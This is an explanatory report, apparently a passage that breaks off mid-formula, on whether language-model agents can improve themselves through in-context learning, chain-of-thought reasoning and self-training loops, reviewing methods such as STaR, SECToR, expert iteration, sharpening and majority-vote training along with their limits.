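# Can In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Let Language-Model Agents Improve Themselves Without Human Supervision?

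## What is meant by a model improving itself without human supervision?

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence research, is a process in which an AI system uses its own attempts to get better. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design more capable successors. Researchers have recently built small versions of the process with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One argument for going further is that these models can already pick up a task from examples in the text they receive and reach better answers by writing out intermediate steps. If these abilities let a model produce better work than it normally would, the model could learn from that work and repeat the process, with no human checking the results. How plausible this is depends a good deal on which kinds of human involvement "no human" rules out.

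### Models, weights and context

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal processing units affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, to improve its performance. Developers first train the model this way on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months. The weights then stay fixed ("frozen") unless someone trains the model again.

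The context is the text the model works from when it answers: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever it has written so far. A model can use new information in its context immediately, but the context is normally discarded when the task ends, while the weights remain.

In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or notes in the context, with the weights unchanged. A survey of prompting techniques, *The Prompt Report* (2024), reproduces a standard illustration:

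```
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

The first line shows the task, and a capable model completes the second with "fromage". The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from such examples or recognises a task from its training.

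A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In the best-known example, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the model works out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

```
Answering at once:   27
Writing the steps:   23 - 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9
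```

Wei and colleagues used in-context learning to get models to write out reasoning steps. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the model imitated the format. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on a benchmark of school maths problems, while small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did not improve. Developers now train models to reason this way without needing examples in each prompt.

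### Two ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer collects examples, often thousands, that pair an input with the desired output, and runs the training algorithm until the model tends to produce similar outputs. The model keeps what it learns after the examples are gone. A person doesn't have to write the examples, so a model can also train on its own answers, good or bad.

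Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to imitate. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic test, such as checking whether a program runs correctly or a final number matches the answer key. With an automatic test, people don't have to grade each attempt, but someone still has to build the test.

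### From a model to an agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again. The prompts, tools, memory and code that make this possible are the agent's scaffold, which some researchers call a harness.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time t as a pair:

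A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic (the code that controls what runs when). The pair excludes the agent's working state, such as its current plan, because the agent discards that state when the task ends. So under this definition, an agent that adapts within one task, by in-context learning or a long chain of thought, has not improved itself unless the gain is saved in the weights or the scaffold.

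A self-improvement loop does the saving. The agent generates attempts, something evaluates them, and an update changes the agent for next time. Slightly simplified, the formula that Ren and colleagues give is

A_(t+1) = U(A_t, E(A_t, C_t))

where C_t is the set of tasks, E runs the agent on them and returns a learning signal (attempts, scores, critiques), and U turns that signal into a lasting change.

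An agent can improve through changes to the model's weights, made by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the attempts that scored well. This is slow and expensive, and it affects everything the model does. The agent can also save a note or a solved example in memory and retrieve it during a later task, so that the model can learn from it in context. Or it can change the rest of the scaffold by improving a prompt, adding a tool or rewriting code. Ren and colleagues count memory as part of the scaffold, but this report treats it separately because a saved note helps only if the model can learn from it in context, whereas a faster search tool helps regardless.

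### Five things people supply

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require a self-improvement loop to be autonomous and continuous. It must run without ongoing human annotation or correction, and each round must build on the last. They allow outside verifiers and even teacher models. This standard is fairly loose, because a loop could count as autonomous even if people wrote every problem and every answer before it started. A risk analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is stricter on this point, holding that "the degree and location of human involvement must be specified".

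Five human inputs cover most of what needs specifying. Suppose a loop trains a model on school maths problems like the one about the apples.

| Human input | Present | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | A teacher has written "9" in the answer key | The model answers twenty times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct |
| Problems | They come from a textbook | The model invents them |
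| The checker | People wrote a program that compares each answer with the key | The model judges its own solutions |
| When to stop, or which version to keep | A researcher watches the scores and picks | The system decides |
| Audit of behaviour | Someone reads the solutions and looks for unwanted changes in the model | Nobody looks |

A loop can remove one form of human input and keep others, and published loops differ in which they remove. Chen, Wang and Qu's July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describes several. STaR, an early method, samples worked solutions, keeps those that reach the known correct answer and fine-tunes the model on them, so it needs both problems and answers. Self-Verified Distillation starts from questions without answers and has the model filter its own solutions. R-Zero uses no human-written tasks; one copy of a model poses problems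 for another. A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of a model's training for several weeks with no human in the loop, proposing changes and deciding which to keep, though people had set its objective and the range of changes it could try.

It is hard to say whether using an outside checker, meaning anything other than the model's own judgement that scores an attempt, counts as human supervision. A proof checker, for example, runs without anyone present, but its designers decided what counts as a valid proof. Outside checkers therefore replace human labour but still rely partly on human judgement.

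### Measuring a gain

Most of the evidence on self-improvement consists of test scores, and two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. Pass@1 is accuracy on one try. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k tries is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem it solves 10% of the time on one try becomes a 65% prospect in ten.

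Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 has risen from 35% to 50%, while pass@20 has fallen from 94% to 50%. Whether the model improved depends on what one wants from it. Pass@1 better reflects what a user gets from asking once. Pass@k better reflects which solutions the model can produce at all, but making use of those solutions requires a way to recognise the correct attempt.

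Either score can mislead if the loop has already used the test. A held-out test consists of problems kept out of the loop and used only to measure progress. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a loop without one that tries 99 changes to a system, none of which helps, and accepts a change whenever its score on the practice problems beats the current best. Scores are noisy, so some useless changes score higher by chance. If the noise is independent from one change to the next and follows a bell curve, the loop will accept about four of the 99 on average and report a gain of roughly 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. On a held-out test, the average gain is zero.

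The held-out problems must not be used for training or for choosing between versions or settings, since each such choice is another chance to pick a lucky score. If a model grades the held-out test, it should be prone to different mistakes from the grader inside the loop. Otherwise, both may well accept the same wrong answers.

### One gain, repeated gains and recursion

A higher score after one round of training is a single gain. A stronger result is repeated gains, where the score on the same held-out test keeps rising from round to round. A loop can produce repeated gains even if its procedure for finding improvements never changes, and many useful systems work this way.

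Recursive self-improvement also requires each gain to make the system better at producing further gains. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), this means the system's successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

Rising scores cannot establish that a system has become better at improving itself, because the system doing the improving and the system being improved usually change together. Gains might grow only because the system has become easier to improve, or shrink near the top of a test even as its skill at improving increases. The direct check is to apply the earlier and later improvement procedures to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test.

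Among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of those, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four swapped improvement procedures while keeping the starting point and budget the same. Of the 90 studies, 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. Sixty percent met the weaker requirement of testing on problems that had played no part in choosing changes. That figure is probably too high, because an AI assistant classified most of the studies, and the share was 45% in a random sample that a human classified.

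Chen, Wang and Qu make a slightly different distinction. They call a loop "bounded self-refinement" when it improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. "Open-ended" recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the improvement mechanism, with no fixed external reference. A system could pass the swap test and still be bounded in this sense if its evaluator stays fixed.

Their survey sorts the literature along two axes. The first is what the system improves:

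- its behaviour in use, including memory and scaffold (393 papers)
- its weights, through a training phase (340)
- the evaluator that scores it (318)
- the research process itself (139)

The remaining 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how closed the loop is. In the least closed loops, a person reviews each change. In the middle group, an automatic signal drives the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. People may still have supplied the problems and the answers, so a loop described as "closed" can still depend on people for some of the five inputs.

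Chen, Wang and Qu report that nearly all of the papers study bounded self-refinement in the middle kind of loop, where humans still audit the output. This is plausible as a broad pattern, but it isn't a precise finding. They give counts for what systems improve but none for how closed the loops are, and a single annotator sorted the papers, largely by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts. Publishing research also involves some human auditing, since anyone who writes a paper about a loop has presumably looked at its results. The survey covers AI companies only through what they publish, which probably leaves out some of the most advanced loops now running.

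## Why might in-context learning and chain of thought be enough?

Because written-out reasoning and good examples usually improve a language model's answers, the same model has two levels of performance: one when it answers at once, and a higher one when it gets more time or a better prompt. The argument for self-improvement is that the higher level can teach the lower one. It has four premises:

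1. A model that reasons step by step, or sees good examples, answers better than the same model answering at once.
2. Training can put those better answers into the weights, or the agent can store them as new examples.
3. The improved model, when it reasons step by step again, does better still.
4. So the cycle can repeat.

Zhang and Parkes (2023) make this argument for chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy improvement operator takes any policy and returns a better one, so a program can apply it repeatedly.

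There is good evidence that models solve more problems when they reason before answering. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu et al., 2022) tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The model solved 17.9% of them when it answered immediately and 56.5% when it used a chain of thought. Sampling many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one (a majority vote) raised this to 74.4%. More elaborate procedures can add to the gain. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), models that wrote several short drafts, summarised them and tried again scored 11% higher on a 2024 competition maths exam than in a single pass.

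This tendency has exceptions, though. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, PaLM-540B did slightly worse with a chain of thought (85.2%) than without one (87.1%).

A developer can also train the better answers into the weights. One way is to have the model solve problems with a chain of thought, delete the reasoning, and fine-tune the model to give the answers directly. For examples and notes, the developer can run the model with and without the extra material in its context, and train the version without it to match the version with it, called the "teacher". *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers many variants. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned new facts this way. The trained model reached 89% accuracy when the teacher saw both an article and a worked answer, and did substantially worse when the teacher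 saw only the article. The results therefore depend heavily on the teacher's material, which people sometimes supply. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), for example, gives the teacher the reference solution to each problem.

The third premise is harder to establish, because a model could learn better answers to the questions it practised on without getting better at reasoning through harder ones. The best reason to expect its reasoning to improve as well originally came from board games.

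### What a game supplies

In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a method called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" is a slow search that runs 10,000 simulated games before each move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move almost instantly. Each round has three steps:

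1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the search works out good moves for positions from those games.
2. Training produces a new apprentice that imitates the search's moves.
3. The new apprentice guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the search stronger.

In a preliminary test, an apprentice trained on the search's moves played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games. A search guided by that apprentice then beat the unguided search in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. In Hex, better intuition therefore made the slow thinking much better, as the third premise requires.

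AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, took this approach much further. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search uses both to look ahead and produces better move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then reduces

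(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a term that keeps the weights small. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

The second term in the formula has a close counterpart in language models, which can also learn to imitate the output of their own slower thinking. The first term often has no counterpart. The rules of the game determine z regardless of what the network predicts, but when a model finishes reasoning about whether a tax cut will raise employment, no such rule determines whether its answer is correct.

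The search can also use the rules to compute exactly where each move leads, whereas each step in a chain of thought is only the model's plausible guess. Self-play keeps producing new positions against an opponent of equal strength, so people don't have to supply the problems. Zhang and Parkes also cite a proof that AlphaZero's kind of search improves on any starting policy. Chain of thought has no such guarantee, as PaLM's ARC score shows.

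In his 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed extending the cycle beyond games. He used AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as the model and suggested replacing its search with another way to get better decisions from many calls to the same system, such as breaking a question into parts or letting the system "think longer". In a later discussion of the essay, he agreed that the Go program is "better-grounded" than his general scheme, because one side wins a simulated game even when both play badly.

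*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

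This method needs the person but no answer key. Christiano and colleagues write that a human "must be involved", because without an external objective, the only standard for a good answer is in how the person divides questions and combines answers. In their experiments, a hand-written program stood in for the person on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. In the self-improvement argument, the model takes over the person's part as well, a step Christiano and colleagues did not take.

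### A model that taught itself to add

Zhang and Parkes tested the whole cycle on addition with a method called SECToR. They used ByT5, a small language model with 582 million weights, which got only 4% of one-digit sums right even with ten examples in its prompt.

They began with ordinary supervision. A script wrote about half a million correct examples, with numbers of one to six digits. Some examples taught the model to give the sum directly. Others taught it a single step of reasoning, which shortens the problem by a digit:

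```
Problem:          141 + 123
Last digits:      1 + 3 = 4, so the answer ends in 4
Left to solve:    14 + 12
```

After this training, the model could do the reasoning step almost perfectly on seven-digit numbers, which it had never seen, but it was still poor at adding them directly. The loop exploits this gap. From seven digits on, the model produced all of its own training data, and nothing checked that data against the true sums.

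To solve a new, longer sum, the model removed one digit and guessed the rest directly. It then removed another digit and guessed again, until it had removed five. It used the most common of the five guesses as its answer. A mistake in a late step could not affect earlier guesses. The model also solved each problem in both orders, a + b and b + a, and the loop discarded the problem if the answers differed.

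The model then trained on what was left. It moved on to numbers one digit longer once it got at least 75% of direct sums and 100% of reasoning steps right on a test of 128 problems of each kind.

The loop ran for 22 rounds. The model mastered 28-digit sums but failed to complete the round for 29 digits. The last successful version could still add numbers of up to 29 digits directly with 98–100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and 2% at 34.

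Zhang and Parkes attribute the end of the run to accumulated errors, which they call error avalanching. Some wrong sums passed the checks, and the next version learned from them and produced worse data. They suspect that a larger model or a stricter check would have kept the loop going longer. A smaller version of the model, which needed correct examples of up to eight digits to get started, reached 24 digits.

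A later experiment suggests that 29 digits is not the limit. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model started with 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits and taught itself to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. It wrote the digits in reverse order, which makes addition easier because carrying also runs from right to left.

SECToR trained without being given correct answers after six digits, but it still relied on other human input. People chose addition as the task, wrote the program that drew the random numbers and decided that each round should add one digit. They designed the checks, using their knowledge that order doesn't matter in a sum. They also set the thresholds for moving on and examined the final model's errors. Zhang and Parkes note that the model arguably did not learn *how* to teach itself, since the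 surrounding program organised the lessons, so in that sense its repeated gains were not recursive.

### The first results, in 2022

Two earlier experiments tried the idea on more varied questions. The first, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights. The prompt for CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions, contained ten questions and worked solutions from Wei and colleagues, with the solutions slightly edited. The model then wrote a rationale and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. STaR kept the rationales that led to the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the new version to write the next batch.

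A loop like this learns nothing from problems the model gets wrong. So when the model missed a question, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct answer and asked for a rationale that led to it. They then trained the model on that rationale without the hint, as if it had solved the problem unaided.

| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
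| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the correct answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, a model trained with STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained directly on the answers, which scored 73.0%. On adding numbers of one to five digits, the STaR model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds.

The GSM8K result is weaker than the near-doubling over ordinary fine-tuning suggests. After dozens of rounds, the model had usable solutions to only 28.7% of the training problems, and the rest contributed nothing. Checking only the final answer also meant that solutions with bad reasoning were accepted. Guessing among five options is right about a fifth of the time, and some of the rationales that were kept merely asserted that the chosen option fitted.

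STaR kept all five human inputs. People supplied the problems, the answers and the check against the answer key. They also stopped training when scores levelled off and reported the best result, and they read samples of the rationales. But the model wrote nearly all of the reasoning itself, which was new. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), such repeated bootstrapping, now done with reinforcement learning, has been the main method behind recent reasoning models.

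Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-540B on its own solutions without using an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers kept every solution that reached the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Some of the fine-tuning examples included the reasoning, and others gave only the answer.

| Accuracy (%), before → after | One chain of thought | Majority vote |
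| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5 → 73.5 | 74.4 → 82.1 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 70.6 → 76.2 | 78.2 → 83.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 85.2 → 88.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science and common sense) | 86.4 → 93.0 | 90.0 → 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 (does one sentence follow from another?) | 58.9 → 65.3 | 64.5 → 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 (a harder version) | 60.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 67.9 |

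The GSM8K row fits the first three premises well. Before training, voting scored 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for a single attempt. After training, a single attempt scored 73.5%, nearly matching the earlier vote, and voting rose to 82.1%. A model trained on all six question sets also improved by 1 to 10 points on six benchmarks it was not trained on, so it had not just memorised answers.

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove more of the human input. When the model invented its own maths questions from ten real ones, its single-attempt score rose to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% using the real questions. Another test involved no training and was a small-scale example of the argument's in-context version. The model wrote the worked examples for its own prompt. Only about 43% of its solutions were correct, yet with voting the examples worked almost as well as human-written ones (74.2% against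 74.4%).

In the main experiment, people still supplied the questions and the worked examples in the prompt, chose the voting rule and the length of training, and evaluated the results. Model size also affected the results. On UL2, a much weaker public model, the same method raised the GSM8K voting score only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and a few scores on other benchmarks fell slightly.

### Conditions for the argument to work

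**Reliable selection.** The loop has to keep better answers than the model would normally give. Majority voting does this only where the model is already right fairly often. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts, each correct with probability p. The majority is correct with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is 68% if p is 0.6 but only 32% if p is 0.4. On questions the model usually gets wrong, voting therefore selects worse training data than a single attempt would. Real questions are often kinder than this, because wrong answers scatter. Huang and colleagues found that wrong majorities on GSM8K tended to be narrow ones. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. Voting also requires answers that a program can match exactly, as *Semantic Voting* (2025)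 points out, which rules out essays and most other open-ended work.

Errors can build up over repeated rounds of self-training. If each round kept 98% of the previous round's accuracy, 64% of the original accuracy would remain after 22 rounds. Checks like SECToR's catch random slips but can miss consistent ones. A model that always forgot the final carry would give the same wrong sum whichever order the numbers were added in. Training may also weaken the signal that the checks depend on. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR's approach often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

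**Transfer to harder problems.** Each round has to let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Addition is unusually suited to this, because the same step works on numbers of any length and adding a digit makes a problem slightly harder. It is much less clear how to make problems slightly harder in biology or law. Even in school maths, STaR left most of the training problems unsolved.

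**Gains that last over many rounds.** Anthony and colleagues point out that the slow expert's lead over the fast apprentice limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round. For the cycle to continue, slow thinking has to improve about as fast as quick answers do. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, PaLM's majority vote on GSM8K was 18 points ahead of a single chain of thought before training and 9 points ahead afterwards. The lead also shrank on the other five benchmarks. Part of the reason may be sharpening, in which a model learns to give the answers it already favoured more often, so its answers vary less and a vote improves on them less. A second round would probably have gained less, but Huang and colleagues reported only one.

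## In theory, what can a model gain from its own outputs?

A simple objection to self-improvement is that a model can't learn anything new from text it wrote itself. If a model never learned when a village church was built, then writing a thousand guesses and training on the most popular one won't give it the date. Information theory has a precise form of this objection, the data processing inequality. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states it, if a source W produces data X, and some process turns X into Y, then

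I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(Y; W), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about W. Processing can lose information about the source but never add any.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies this to self-improvement loops. In round t, the model P_t generates data Q_t, and training on that data produces the next model. If neither step uses any other signal about the subject X, then

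I(X; P_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; P_t, Q_t) = I(X; P_t)

The equality holds because the data consist of the model's output plus random noise that is independent of X. The model ends with at most the information about X that it had at the start, however many rounds the loop runs.

This theorem covers only closed loops, and many loops are open. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that a verifier, an environment or fresh data can supply information that the model doesn't determine. Randomness inside the loop, such as sampling more varied answers, changes what the model tries but adds information only if something outside the loop responds to the attempts.

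The inequality also ignores how much computation is needed to extract information. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position. In this sense, they already contained everything AlphaZero learned about good play, but AlphaZero still needed a great deal of computation to learn it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement in general, accepts that computation can make a fixed stock of information more accessible without breaking any law of information theory.

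Whether data contain anything new therefore depends on the model learning from them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) defines learnable information relative to a model with a limited number of weights and limited compute. Such a model has nothing to learn from data that are too simple and can't distinguish data that are too hard from noise. A loop has to keep producing data between these extremes as the model changes.

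### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest where a model's "hidden knowledge" might lie and how training could extract it. Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. A self-generated reward, r_self, scores responses using only that model. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model towards responses with a high self-generated reward, so that the new model π̂ approximately gives

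π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x; π_base)

The simplest such reward is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response. Write y\*(x) for the response that maximises it. A model is then (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P_x[ π̂(y\*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must give the starting model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

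A model may need training to give its own most likely response, because it writes one fragment at a time, and choosing the most likely fragment at each step doesn't always produce the most likely response. Suppose a model starts its response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between two continuations, while after B it always continues the same way. Choosing the most likely fragment each time ("greedy decoding") therefore produces a response with a probability of 30% and misses the one that starts with B, which has a probability of 40%. For long responses, finding the most likely one can be computationally intractable, even though calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

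Majority voting fits the same definition if the reward for a response is the total probability of all responses that reach the same final answer.

How hard sharpening is depends on how often the model already gives the response it should move towards. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π_base(y\*(x) | x) ]

If the model gives its most likely response once in 50 tries on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Filtering responses and fine-tuning on the best ones needs close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need fewer samples, but only under extra assumptions, and their clearest example is a simplified linear model.

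Whether a model's most likely responses are also its best is an empirical question. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt from several models and kept the most likely one. This method beat picking a single random response for every model and task they tried, but it beat greedy decoding only for some. The method tended to fail when the model was weak, or when the reward favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning.

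They then fine-tuned two small models on the selected responses. Compared with greedy decoding, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. People supplied the problems, and the researchers reported results for the best version saved during training, so these figures also depend on human choices and an answer key.

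### The generation-verification gap

Nothing in the definition of sharpening requires the favoured answers to be correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgement of its own answers improves them. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average quality of a model's responses, such as accuracy. The verifier g gives each response a score, û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, which can be as simple as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". f[w(û_g)] stands for the responses of the generator f after this weighting. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

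Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16), or 77%, are correct. The gap is the difference between 77% and the original 60%, or 17 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever its original accuracy.

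If fine-tuning reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error ε, one round of training gains at least the gap minus ε. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

They sampled 128 answers to each question from models of many sizes, and the results varied a great deal by task:

- **School maths.** The smallest models had almost no positive gap on GSM8K. With a suitable verification prompt, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.
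- **Trivia.** The gap was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.
- **Sudoku.** On 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models benefited. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%.

The information objection predicts the trivia result. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a grid seems much easier than filling one in, yet most of the models could not use that advantage. Even when checking is easy in principle, a particular model may not be able to do it.

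Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and verifier. The gap was larger when the verifier was more capable and smaller when the generator was, because better generators make errors that are harder to spot. In self-improvement, one model fills both roles, so both change together. When the researchers repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model's answers had become less varied.

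The loop didn't train on an answer key, but people supplied the problems, wrote the verification prompts and decided how many rounds to run. In the one-round tests, the researchers also used the key to find the best cut-off scores for accepting answers.

### An example with three votes

A small calculation shows how a loop can make steady progress and still run into a ceiling. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and the model makes three independent attempts, each correct with probability p. The loop repeats this vote many times and trains the model until it gives each answer exactly as often as that answer won. Its new accuracy on the problem is

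p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

and the change in accuracy is p′ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Now suppose 70% of problems start at 0.6 and the other 30% start at 0.4.

| Round | Problems starting at 0.6 | Problems starting at 0.4 | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.559 |
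| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.621 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

Average accuracy rises every round but can never pass 0.70. The untrained model could also have reached 0.70 by taking a vote over a very large number of attempts. Training gives a single attempt the accuracy of that vote, which saves a lot of computation but solves no problem that the vote got wrong.

Meanwhile, pass@20 falls from almost 100% to 70%. The loop cannot detect this drop, because its attempts end up in perfect agreement on both kinds of problem.

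*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, even if the answer is wrong. In an experiment with a related reward based on confidence, the researchers trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was correct.

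Another of their tests doesn't fit this account. They trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The researchers had chosen test problems that the model was already known to learn easily, so we can't infer much about how common the effect is. But the effect shouldn't happen at all in the voting example, which treats each problem as if it had a separate model.

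### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it is a mistake to treat problems separately, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. At each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each problem, which is a direction for changing the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It then adds up the gradients for a batch of problems. They found that in batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own problem, and matters mainly if the errors from many wrong labels add up.

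Let G_gold be the update that the correct answers would produce, and G_mv the update from majority votes. Wilson and colleagues write

G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E_⊥

Here β is the shrinkage, the share of the correct update that the votes don't produce. E_⊥ is the misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the correct one. If the correct answers would move the model a kilometre north, shrinkage means that it doesn't get as far, and misdirection means that it drifts east or west. Shrinkage slows training, much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes where the model ends up.

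Whether misdirection matters depends on how errors add up. If B arrows of equal length point in random directions, their sum grows only as √B, but if they share a direction, it grows as B. Proposition 2 in the paper applies this to the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update, R_⊥ = ‖E_⊥‖ / ‖G_gold‖:

R_⊥² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

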